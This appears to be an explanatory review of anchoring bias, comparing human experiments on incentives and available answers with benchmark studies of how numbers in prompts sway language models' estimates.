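# Anchoring in language models under incentives and with the correct answer available

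## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the shift of an estimate toward a number seen shortly beforehand. Psychologists call that number an anchor, and it can have this effect even when it has nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. They have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s, and computer scientists now run much the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

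Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel gave 10 and 45 per cent when it gave 65. Tversky and Kahneman also reported that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Later experimenters tested this finding more stringently.

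### Two procedures and two kinds of anchor

The wheel experiment used what researchers now call the two-step procedure, in which people first compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They asked a model how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and let it answer only "Higher" or "Lower". Then they asked for the number, with the first exchange still in the model's context.

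In the other common procedure, numerical priming, a number precedes an unrelated question and nobody asks for a comparison. One item by Huang and colleagues says that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The idea goes back to *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), which tested whether a number could sway a judgment when the experimenter did not ask people to compare the two. In the first study, students drew a slip of paper that always read 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, others with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and all then estimated the number of countries. Students who had drawn the number gave higher estimates than students who had drawn none. From five studies, Wilson and colleagues concluded that such an anchor works only if people pay enough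 attention to it, that it affects people who know the subject less, and that a warning does little to prevent the effect.

Anchors differ in their value as evidence, however they are delivered. An irrelevant anchor, such as the output of a random-number generator, carries no information about the quantity being estimated, while an informative anchor gives some reason to treat it as evidence. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models identical numbers, described once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. Any movement towards the random number is a mistake. Moving towards the reference figure may be reasonable for someone who does not know the answer, but Jhang points out that a model that does know it may reasonably ignore both. Many two-step experiments fall between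 these two cases, because a person who is asked "is it higher or lower than 2,500?" may suspect that the questioner chose 2,500 for a reason.

### The anchoring index

Researchers compare experiments by measuring susceptibility, which is how far answers move when only the anchor changes. The usual measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first asked a calibration group for estimates without an anchor, then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. Both anchors were therefore extreme for the group but still numbers that some people would have offered unprompted. On one question, answered in miles, the median estimate was 800 without an anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

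The anchoring index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 50 and 150, and the median estimates are 90 and 110. The estimates differ by 20 and the anchors by 100, so the index is 0.2. The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates copy it. In the wheel experiment, it is 20 ÷ 55, about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual range in human experiments at 0.4 to 0.6, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, uses a human baseline of about 0.49.

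Plain differences work badly for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as populations or distances in space. With anchors of 100 and 1,000,000 and estimates of 1,000 and 100,000, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, yet the index is only about 0.1 because the largest numbers dominate the calculation. Jhang therefore takes natural logarithms of all four numbers first, which turns ratios into differences and gives an index of 0.5 in the same case. Jhang's anchors are much closer together, at 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. For a true value of 100, they are 150 and 66.7, and estimates of 110 and 95 give a logarithmic index of ln(110/95) ÷ ln(150/66.7) = 0.147 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.18. The plain index is nearly the same over such a narrow range.

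The index measures dependence on the anchor, not accuracy. Someone who answers 500 after both anchors has an index of 0, even if the correct answer is 100. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index for each question because a few questions produced negative ones, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor. As a result, random variation raises the average instead of canceling out. They also count a question as clearly anchored only if the difference is statistically significant and the index exceeds 0.4, so a consistent index of 0.3 would not count.

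Tests of numerical priming often have no pair of high and low anchors. For these, Huang and colleagues use a relative error, which is the average size of the change between answers with and without the stray number, as a fraction of the answer without it. This measure doesn't show whether answers rose or fell. It will also be above zero for a model whose answers vary a good deal between attempts, even if the stray number has no influence, so they also require a significance test.

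### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and moves away from it in steps until a value seems plausible. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so the person stops at the side of the range nearest the anchor. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people described such steps only when they had supplied the starting point themselves, as when someone works down from 0°C to guess the freezing point of vodka. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, had objected that the account applies only to anchors outside the plausible range. In an earlier experiment on a house listed at $74,900, prices between $65,900 and $83,900 had all worked as anchors, though all of them were plausible. The account also implies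 that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and did not find it. The first study is a weak test, though, because people with a time limit reported feeling hardly any more hurried than the others, even though they spent less than half as long on the questionnaire.

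Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility in its place. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is about that long and recalls knowledge that fits. That knowledge is still easy to recall when the person estimates the length, and it biases the estimate. In one test they asked 32 students, half about the Brandenburg Gate and half about Cologne Cathedral, whether the building was larger or smaller than an anchor in one dimension, such as height. They then asked for an estimate of either that dimension or a different one, such as width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension should not have mattered. Later evidence is mixed at best. Bahník and Strack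 (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, offered support. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no sign of the mechanism, although anchoring itself remained robust. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified, and cite a later paper by Bahník among their reasons.

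Strack and Mussweiler also remarked that someone who already knows the length of the Mississippi should be unaffected by comparing it with an anchor, and that no one had tested this.

### How well the effect replicates

The anchoring effect has held up far better under testing than the theories that try to explain it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), the first report of the Many Labs project, describes attempts to replicate 13 psychological findings in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. The project tested anchoring with four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four produced significant anchoring in every sample.

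Klein and colleagues report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. It was 2.42 for births, 2.23 for Everest, 1.79 for Chicago and 1.17 for the distance to New York. The original study's figure of 0.93 is an average correlation over 15 questions in a different design, so the higher values here do not show that anchoring has grown stronger. Klein and colleagues suggest that some of the variation between samples may come from what people knew, for instance about the height of Everest.

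In their replication, Klein and colleagues dropped the comparison question and told participants that the quantity was above or below the anchor. This made the anchor informative, so the replication doesn't show whether plainly irrelevant numbers have the same effect. The evidence for such anchors is more mixed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) set the anchor by rolling dice in front of participants and found no effect on participants' selling prices for a good.

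### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token it knows will come next. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer such as "110" takes one or a few of these steps. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the question, any instructions, the anchor and whatever else the experimenter includes.

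Because a model's answers are drawn at random, the same prompt can yield 95 on one attempt and 110 on the next. Huang and colleagues therefore asked a model each two-step question 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one, and compared the medians. Jhang made each call independent, so that no answer could affect a later one. Psychologists cannot run independent trials with both anchors on the same person, who would remember the first anchor when given the second, so they usually compare different groups.

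Developers first train a model to predict the next token across large collections of text. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of text in which they work towards the answer. The model uses this trace when computing its final tokens, so the trace can change the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

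Confidence here means how strongly a model's probabilities favour its own answer before it is given an anchor. A model that assigns 95 per cent probability to one value is confident in this sense, regardless of how it would answer if asked how sure it was.

In some models, researchers can read these probabilities directly, which gives a finer measure than the answers alone. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) presents candidate values as labelled options, reads the probability of each label, and averages over different orders of the options. The anchor's effect is then a shift in the probability-weighted average of the candidate values. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) compares the whole distribution after a low and a high anchor, and estimates how much the anchor contributes to each candidate's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it).

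### Removed or hidden

An anchoring index computed from median answers can miss an effect of the anchor. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent probability on 100 and 30 per cent on 80 after an anchor of 50, and 70 per cent on 100 and 30 per cent on 120 after an anchor of 150. The median answer is 100 both times, so the index is 0. The probability-weighted averages are 94 and 106, which give an index of 0.12.

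Susceptibility to an anchor is hidden when it is absent from the answers tested but remains in the output probabilities, or returns under other wording or on harder questions. A model might ignore the anchor in a question about a fjord because it has met many questions of that form, but follow the same number in a sales report. Susceptibility has been removed only if the anchor's effect stays near zero in all these cases. No finite set of tests can prove this, but more varied tests give stronger support for a claim of removal.

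Do language models still anchor when they have an incentive to be accurate, or when the prompt contains reference data, meaning correct information from which they can read or work out the answer? When a remedy lowers the anchoring index, does it remove the susceptibility to anchoring or only hide it?

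## What payment and an easy correct answer do to anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman found that payment made no difference, but they may have paid too little for anyone to try harder. The wheel experiment also did not test people who can find the answer, because a participant with no idea how many African countries belonged to the United Nations could not have found the right percentage by trying. Both doubts matter to economists, who want to know whether anchoring explains the mistakes of forecasters and investors. Those people usually have money at stake and relevant data in front of them.

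### A forecast that participants could work out

*Anchoring* (Meub, Proeger and Bizer, 2013) addressed both doubts in one experiment. Economic forecasts tend to stay too close to current values and to cluster together, and economists increasingly blamed anchoring for this. Meub and colleagues objected that the classic experiments were poor evidence for that explanation because they didn't pay for accuracy, give participants feedback to learn from or offer a strategy that would lead to an unbiased prediction. Their own experiment paid for accuracy, gave feedback and let participants work out the rational forecast instead of guessing. They collected more than 5,000 forecasts from 455 participants, about 11 each.

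Without payment or an anchor, only 42 per cent of forecasts were rational, even though the correct answer was within participants' reach. With an anchor, the share fell by nearly two-thirds, to 15 per cent.

This suggests that an anchor does more than fill a gap in knowledge. The people who saw the anchor could have done the same calculation as those who did not, but fewer of them did it, or fewer trusted the result. One plausible reason is that the anchor already looks like a tolerable forecast, so the calculation seems less worthwhile.

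Payment reduced the average bias to a third of its original size, which could have happened in at least two ways. Suppose that unpaid forecasts miss the rational value by 30 units on average, always in the direction of the anchor, and that paid forecasts miss it by 10. Everyone may have moved two-thirds of the way towards the right answer. Or two-thirds of the people who had been following the anchor may have done the calculation and ended up with no bias, while the others carried on as before. In that case, payment would have reduced the number of people who guessed without weakening the anchor's effect on those who still did.

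The bias doubled when Meub and colleagues made the forecasting task more complex, and quadrupled when they raised the underlying risk. In complex tasks, participants with higher cognitive abilities were less biased on average. Practice did not reduce the bias, even with feedback. The anchor also narrowed the spread of forecasts when the task was risky or mentally demanding, so agreement among forecasters may reflect a shared anchor rather than accuracy.

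The journal article that followed, *Can anchoring explain biased forecasts?* (Meub and Proeger, 2016), makes a more limited claim about payment. It reports that payment reduced anchoring only in simple forecasting tasks, and that complexity and risk increased the bias despite payment. Meub and Proeger are slightly more hopeful about practice and ability, which reduced the bias in some conditions. The restriction to simple tasks makes sense if payment works by getting people to calculate, because people who try an easy calculation usually succeed, while those who give up on a hard one can still fall back on the anchor.

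### A month's income for a good estimate

Laboratory payments are usually small, so an economist can argue that people would do better if the stakes were high enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer high stakes. They recruited 1,236 students in 2019 and studied four biases, including anchoring. Students earned no bonus in the first half of the session. In the second half, a correct answer could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

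Each student worked on only two of the four biases, so the anchoring results come from 1,230 answers, two each from about 615 people. Students whose phone number ended in 4 or lower entered the first two digits of their year of birth as the anchor, which gave 19 or 20. The others entered 100 minus those digits, which gave 81 or 80. Nobody could reasonably take these numbers as clues to the answers. As is usual in anchoring experiments, the students first judged whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than the anchor, and then estimated it. All the correct answers lay between 0 and 100, and an estimate within two of the correct answer qualified for the bonus.

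With the ordinary bonus, students' estimates rose by an average of 0.49 units for each extra unit in the anchor. With the larger bonus, worth a month's income, this slope was 0.017 higher, a difference well within chance. Because the anchors clustered tightly around two values, the slope is effectively an anchoring index based on averages instead of medians. The fitted average estimates for anchors of 20 and 80 were 22.5 and 51.9 with the ordinary bonus, and 25.9 and 56.3 with the larger one.

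This null result is informative because the experiment was large enough to detect a reduction like the one Meub and colleagues found. A reduction to a third, like theirs, would have taken the slope to 0.16. By the usual 95 per cent margin, the larger bonus could have lowered it by about 0.14 at most, to 0.35.

Two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of the bonus, and the results for this group were much the same as for all students. The larger bonus raised response times by about 40 per cent across all the tasks. The anchoring task had the smallest increase, 24 per cent, from about 98 seconds per question to 121. Students with more at stake were no less likely to give the anchor itself as their answer. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, most of them experimental economists, to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent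 with the ordinary bonus and by another 25 per cent with the larger one, and their predictions for anchoring were among their least accurate.

The comparison with no bonus is less reliable. Enke and colleagues randomly assigned the two bonuses by session, but everyone answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the difference. With that caveat, the slope without a bonus was within 0.004 of the slope with the ordinary bonus.

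People can solve the problems for the other three biases from what is on the screen, so the results bear on the doubt about whether the correct answer is within reach. In one problem, people estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given that 1 per cent of women have it, 80 per cent of those with it get a positive result, and so do 9.6 per cent of those without it. The answer, about 7.8 per cent, follows from these figures. Yet only 11 per cent of answers to problems in this form came within five percentage points of the correct one, and the larger bonus did not raise that share. The larger bonus also did not significantly improve answers to a logic puzzle about turning over cards.

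Money did help with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The correct price is 5. The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers from 38 per cent to about 48 per cent. People can see that 10 is wrong by checking it, but looking longer at the three cancer figures does little for someone who doesn't know how to combine them. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often lack the right way of looking at a problem and can't easily find it through effort alone. High pay did not come close to removing the bias in any of the four areas.

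### Where extra effort can help

For years, psychologists, including Wilson and colleagues, had found that neither financial incentives nor warnings did much to reduce the effect of an anchor supplied by the experimenter. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* and found that financial incentives had typically failed with supplied anchors, although they cite an experiment by Wright and Anderson (1989) as an exception. Many psychologists took these failures as evidence against the adjustment account, according to which people should move further from the anchor when they have a reason to be accurate.

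Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, proposed that incentives and warnings fail to reduce anchoring only when the anchor is supplied. Someone estimating vodka's freezing point by working down from 0°C knows that the starting point is too high and adjusts deliberately. That takes effort, and money or a warning can encourage more of it. Someone asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 has not chosen 1920 as a starting point. On this view, selective accessibility produces the bias in that case, and trying harder does not correct it. In two experiments, incentives and warnings led people to adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves, but not from anchors the experimenters had supplied.

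The claim about warnings has not held up well in replications, and the original experiment had only 48 participants. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications with 653 participants in total. Anchoring itself was robust, but neither a warning nor a second mental task changed it for either kind of anchor, nor did a person's taste for effortful thinking. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a further attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), who also found evidence against an effect of warnings on self-generated anchors. These replications did not test payment, so they don't bear on the claim about money.

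Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) offered a different explanation for the same contrast. People who start from a number of their own usually know whether to adjust up or down, but people given an anchor often don't, so some adjust up and others down. Suppose the anchor is 100, and half the participants move up by 10 while the other half move down by 10, so that the average estimate is 100. If payment makes everyone adjust twice as far, half of them say 120 and half say 80, and the average is still 100. An experimenter who looks only at the average sees no effect, even though every participant has made more effort.

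If this is right, payment should also work with supplied anchors, as long as people know which way to adjust. Simmons and colleagues found that a motive for accuracy increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor when people knew the direction, and from neither when they didn't. *Effects of Accuracy Motivation and Anchoring on Metacomprehension Judgment and Accuracy* adds further support with two studies of how people judge their own comprehension. Participants saw that their peers had scored 95 per cent, that they had scored 55 per cent, or no score at all. An incentive for accuracy moved judgments further from the 95 per cent anchor but not from the 55 per cent one. Almost anyone can guess that their own score is below 95, but 55 could be too high or too low. Even so, the incentive did not reduce the anchoring bias in either study.

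The direction problem fits the Nairobi result well. A student who has just typed in 80 and has no idea how far away Jupiter is cannot know whether 80 minutes is too many. Offering that student a month's income gives them a strong reason to adjust their answer but no information about whether to move it up or down.

People may stay near an anchor partly for reasons that have little to do with effort. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) argues that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. In six of its seven studies, which had 5,279 participants in total, people were less likely to adjust beyond a certain amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment allowed. Moving six units can feel drastic on a scale that permits seven and modest on one that permits twenty, even though the scale gives no information about the answer. It is not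 clear that paying people who stop early for this reason would make them adjust further.

### Stopping when more thought costs more than it gains

Lieder and colleagues combined these findings in a mathematical model in which anchoring is what they call resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity. In this model, a person has an imprecise belief about the quantity, with some values more plausible than others. Working out the best estimate from that belief would take too long, so the person starts at the anchor and considers a series of small changes. The more plausible the new value is relative to the current one, the more likely the person is to accept the change. The estimate can move in the wrong direction for a while, but after enough steps it no longer depends on the anchor.

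Each step takes time, however, and time has a price. The person therefore chooses the number of steps, *t*, that minimises

total cost = (price of error × expected error after *t* steps) + (price of a step × *t*)

A simplified example shows how this leaves a bias. Suppose the anchor is 40 units too high, each step halves the remaining error, each unit of error costs 1 and each step costs 3. Two steps leave an error of 10, at a total cost of 10 + 6 = 16. Three leave an error of 5 and cost 5 + 9 = 14, and four leave 2.5 and cost 2.5 + 12 = 14.5. The best choice is to stop after three steps, when the estimate is still 5 units too high. If an experimenter quadruples the cost of errors, the best choice is five steps, which leave an error of 1.25. On these assumptions, higher pay reduces the bias, but removing it completely is never worth the cost of the extra steps.

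In this account, unlike the insufficient adjustment account, people stop adjusting when the likely gain from another step no longer justifies the time it takes, so penalties for error and for time should both matter, whoever supplied the anchor. The same team tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018). Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus, learned when a passenger had reached the stop, and predicted when that passenger would leave. Depending on the round, they lost 10 points for each unit of error, 30 points for each second they took, points for both, or none. Points were worth real money, but the maximum bonus was only $0.80 in the first experiment and $2.20 in the second.

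In the first experiment participants had no anchor except their own starting guess. In the second they first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus. Predictions averaged 10.0 minutes of delay after the low anchor and 12.1 after the high one. For each condition, Lieder and colleagues estimated how far participants had moved from their starting point towards the actual departure time, as a percentage of the distance:

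| Condition | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Own starting guess, time free | 43.6 | 57.8 |
| Own starting guess, time costly | 19.6 | 42.5 |
| Supplied anchor, time free | 30.0 | 44.4 |
| Supplied anchor, time costly | 24.5 | 32.0 |

With both kinds of anchor, people adjusted further when errors carried a high penalty and less far when time did. The samples were small, with 24 people in the first experiment and 43 in the second after Lieder and colleagues excluded those who had misunderstood the task. The percentages also exaggerate the bias. The buses ran late at random, so even a perfect forecaster who knew the whole pattern of delays would overestimate the shortest ones and underestimate the longest. That forecaster would score well below 100 without being anchored to anything, so the differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

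Enke and colleagues say that their experiment tests this model directly and that the model fails. They have a good case. A student who could win a month's income should take more steps, which should weaken the link between the estimate and the anchor even if the student knows nothing about Jupiter. The students took about a quarter longer, but the link stayed as strong as before. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people in ordinary conversation may reasonably treat a number in a question as a hint, but these students had no reason to, because they had just produced the number from their own phone number and birth year. A defender of the model can still reply that the students did not necessarily spend the extra 24 seconds adjusting. The time-pressure experiments by Röseler and colleagues also count somewhat against this model, since it makes the same prediction about people in a hurry.

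The bus experiments show that incentives can change how far people move from a supplied anchor, at least when they have relevant examples to draw on, get feedback after every prediction and can see what each second costs them. The Nairobi experiment shows that this effect does not carry over to general-knowledge questions, even when the payment is far larger.

### Why the experiments disagree

The size of the payment explains very little of its effect on anchoring. A bonus of a dollar or two affected anchoring in predictions about buses, but $130 had no effect on anchoring in estimates about Jupiter. Whether extra effort can lead participants to a better answer explains more. In a simple forecasting task, a participant who makes the effort can calculate an answer without relying on the anchor. A student answering the Jupiter question would need to remember the planet's distance and the speed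 of light. Without those facts, two minutes of hard thought produce no better starting point than the anchor on the screen.

Payment therefore works only if it makes people do something differently, and the same holds for a payment promised to a language model. People might do a calculation, search their memory for longer, or adjust further in a direction they know to be right. When they can do none of these, they only spend more time on the question. This accounts for the limit to simple tasks in Meub and Proeger's article, and for the gap between the bat-and-ball question and the cancer question in Nairobi. It also fits a 1999 survey by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, cited by Enke and colleagues, which found no replicated study in which raising incentives alone made violations of rationality disappear.

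The experiments also differ in what they compare. Meub and colleagues compared payment with no payment, while the only randomised comparison in Nairobi was between a small bonus and a huge one. If most of the effect comes from being paid at all, rather than from the amount, the Nairobi design could miss it. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the slope there was the same without any bonus. But the unpaid answers always came first, so this evidence is not conclusive.

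Knowing the answer protects people from anchoring differently than being able to work it out. Strack and Mussweiler's remark about someone who already knows the length of the Mississippi concerns a person who can recall the answer. According to the review by Lieder and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were immune to the anchor, but other experimenters found that familiarity and expertise did not eliminate the effect, and that expertise at best reduced it. An expert on house prices can know a lot about houses without knowing the price of a particular one, so we would expect expertise to give only partial protection.

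A correct answer protects people from anchoring less reliably when they have to work it out. Tversky and Kahneman found that people who estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 sometimes multiply the first four numbers, get 24, and adjust upwards from there. They could calculate the product, 40,320, on paper in a minute, but that doesn't help them if they estimate instead.

The forecasting experiment also showed a gap between having the correct answer available and working it out. Among the unpaid forecasts that Meub and colleagues collected with an anchor present, 15% were correct. Payment narrowed the gap. More generally, payment often reduces anchoring in people when they have some way to use the extra effort, but it seldom eliminates the effect.

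## The view that models have a persistent anchoring bias

Several research groups have concluded that anchoring is a lasting trait of language models. They report that a number in the prompt moves the answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. They find this in models from different developers and in tasks ranging from trivia to price negotiation, and they find that simple instructions do not stop it. Some also argue that the way models process text makes the effect unavoidable. If they are right, promising a model a reward or putting the correct figure in the prompt should do little to reduce anchoring, much as offering a month's income did little to reduce it among the students in Nairobi.

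### The SynAnchors benchmark

The broadest evidence comes from SynAnchors, the set of 100 questions that includes the fjord and pelican items. Huang and colleagues released their paper on it in May 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Sixty questions use the two-step procedure and 40 use numerical priming. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted candidate questions, and human annotators chose among them and looked up the true values. One two-step question asks how much water commercial avocado growers use worldwide each year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. One priming item mentions 939 socks in a drawer and then asks how many billion trees are in the Amazon rainforest (about 390).

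Huang and colleagues asked nearly every model each question 100 times per condition and discarded the highest and lowest 15 per cent of answers. They counted a question as anchored only if the difference between conditions was statistically significant and either the index was above 0.4, for two-step questions, or the average relative change was above 0.2, for priming questions.

By these standards, 22 to 61 per cent of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven models.

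| Model | Released | Two-step index | Two-step questions anchored | Priming questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | September 2024 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | September 2024 | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
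| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | April 2025 | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two smallest models did worst and the two reasoning models did best, but even the reasoning models followed the anchor on about a third of the two-step questions. Six of the eleven models had an average index of at least 0.4, which is within or above the usual human range. The main argument for a persistent bias is that the effect shrinks as models improve but remained in the best models tested.

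The top figure of 61 per cent is not very reliable because it is based on few questions. Huang and colleagues left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers, and the smallest model often failed to give them. That model's published percentages fit only one set of counts, 22 of 36 priming questions and 1 of 2 two-step questions.

### What the benchmark counts as anchoring

The annotators picked questions that were unlikely to appear in the models' training data, and ran tests to check that the models couldn't answer them from memory. For example, they preferred the Eiffel Tower's shrinkage in winter to its height, because many texts give the height. This is a sensible way to study anchoring, and psychologists do much the same. But the 22 to 61 per cent comes from questions chosen this way, and is weak evidence of how often anchors sway models in ordinary use. A few questions, such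 as how much one would pay for a cinema ticket, have no correct answer.

The two-step anchors also lie between half and twice the true value, so they are fairly good hints. A model that copied the high anchor in the avocado question would be 57 per cent too high, while a blind guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The model can't check how close an anchor is, but it may well have learned from human text that the figure in such a question is usually roughly right. Some of what SynAnchors counts as bias could therefore be reasonable guessing.

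Taking the absolute value of the index has a smaller effect. It counts a question with an index of −0.5 as anchored, even though the answers move away from the anchor. Random variation also raises the average, but the medians should be fairly stable with 100 answers per condition, so this probably explains only a little of the two-step result.

The priming measure has more serious problems. It compares answers with and without an extra sentence, and any extra sentence might change an answer. A sentence about socks with no number in it would have been a natural control, as would a second version with a different number. Without either, the test can't show that answers moved towards 939, or that the number caused the change. A model with no anchoring could also pass the 0.2 threshold if its answers have a standard deviation of about a third of their average.

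That leaves the significance test as the main safeguard, but discarding the extreme answers weakens it because the remaining answers vary less than the full set. If Huang and colleagues ran an ordinary t-test on the remaining answers, as their description suggests, then for answers that follow a bell curve it would give a false positive about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

This matters most for the claim about irrelevant numbers, because the priming questions are the part of SynAnchors where the number is plainly irrelevant. The counts are high for the smallest models, whose answers may also vary most. They are 5 of 39 questions for GPT-4o and 2 of 40 for Qwen3-235B, which chance alone could produce. In the larger models, most of the anchoring that SynAnchors found came from the two-step questions, where a model has some reason to treat the number as a hint.

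### Newer models and other tasks

All eleven models were released by April 2025, so the prevalence figures are well out of date. Jhang reran part of the benchmark in autumn 2026, using 30 SynAnchors questions and 20 new ones, and described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The average index was small in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, and 0.039 in OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. In a pilot on ten other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many correctly that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for it. The best models could by then answer questions that annotators had picked for their obscurity.

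The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence for a persistent bias. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025 that Jhang ran without reasoning, had an index of about 0.946, meaning it almost copied numbers that the prompt had described as random. The model could not reasonably have treated those numbers as evidence, so this is anchoring in the strict sense.

A low index may also depend on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b but fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B. Jhang treats these averages as descriptive, not as confirmed effects, but they suggest that a model can appear immune in one format and less so in another, which is consistent with hidden susceptibility.

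Supporters of the view can also point to anchoring outside trivia. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found it in simulated price negotiations. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models changed the scores they gave to a piece of work when the prompt included details of earlier attempts. Those details included a previous score, an attempt number and notes about revision, so the score alone may not be responsible. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested how well models found errors in short passages when the prompt suggested a number of errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude models followed the suggestion, but Gemini models followed it much less. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared several cognitive biases, and only anchoring went in the same direction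 as in humans in all seven models.

These results show that the effect is widespread, but most of the numbers used as anchors are relevant to the answer. A seller's opening price is evidence of what the seller will accept, and an earlier grade is evidence of the work's quality. A user who mentions five errors may have counted them. The effect also does not appear in every model. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a smartwatch. An anchor changed GPT-4o's price, had less effect on GPT-4.5's, and made no difference to the other three.

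### Telling a model to ignore the number

The claim that instructions don't help comes mainly from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024; published in a journal in 2026). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from research on human biases. GPT-4's anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people. Telling the models to ignore the hint, to reason step by step, or to reflect on a first answer and revise it did not reliably remove the effect when the hint was an expert's opinion. Lou and Sun instead recommend collecting hints from several angles, so that no single one dominates.

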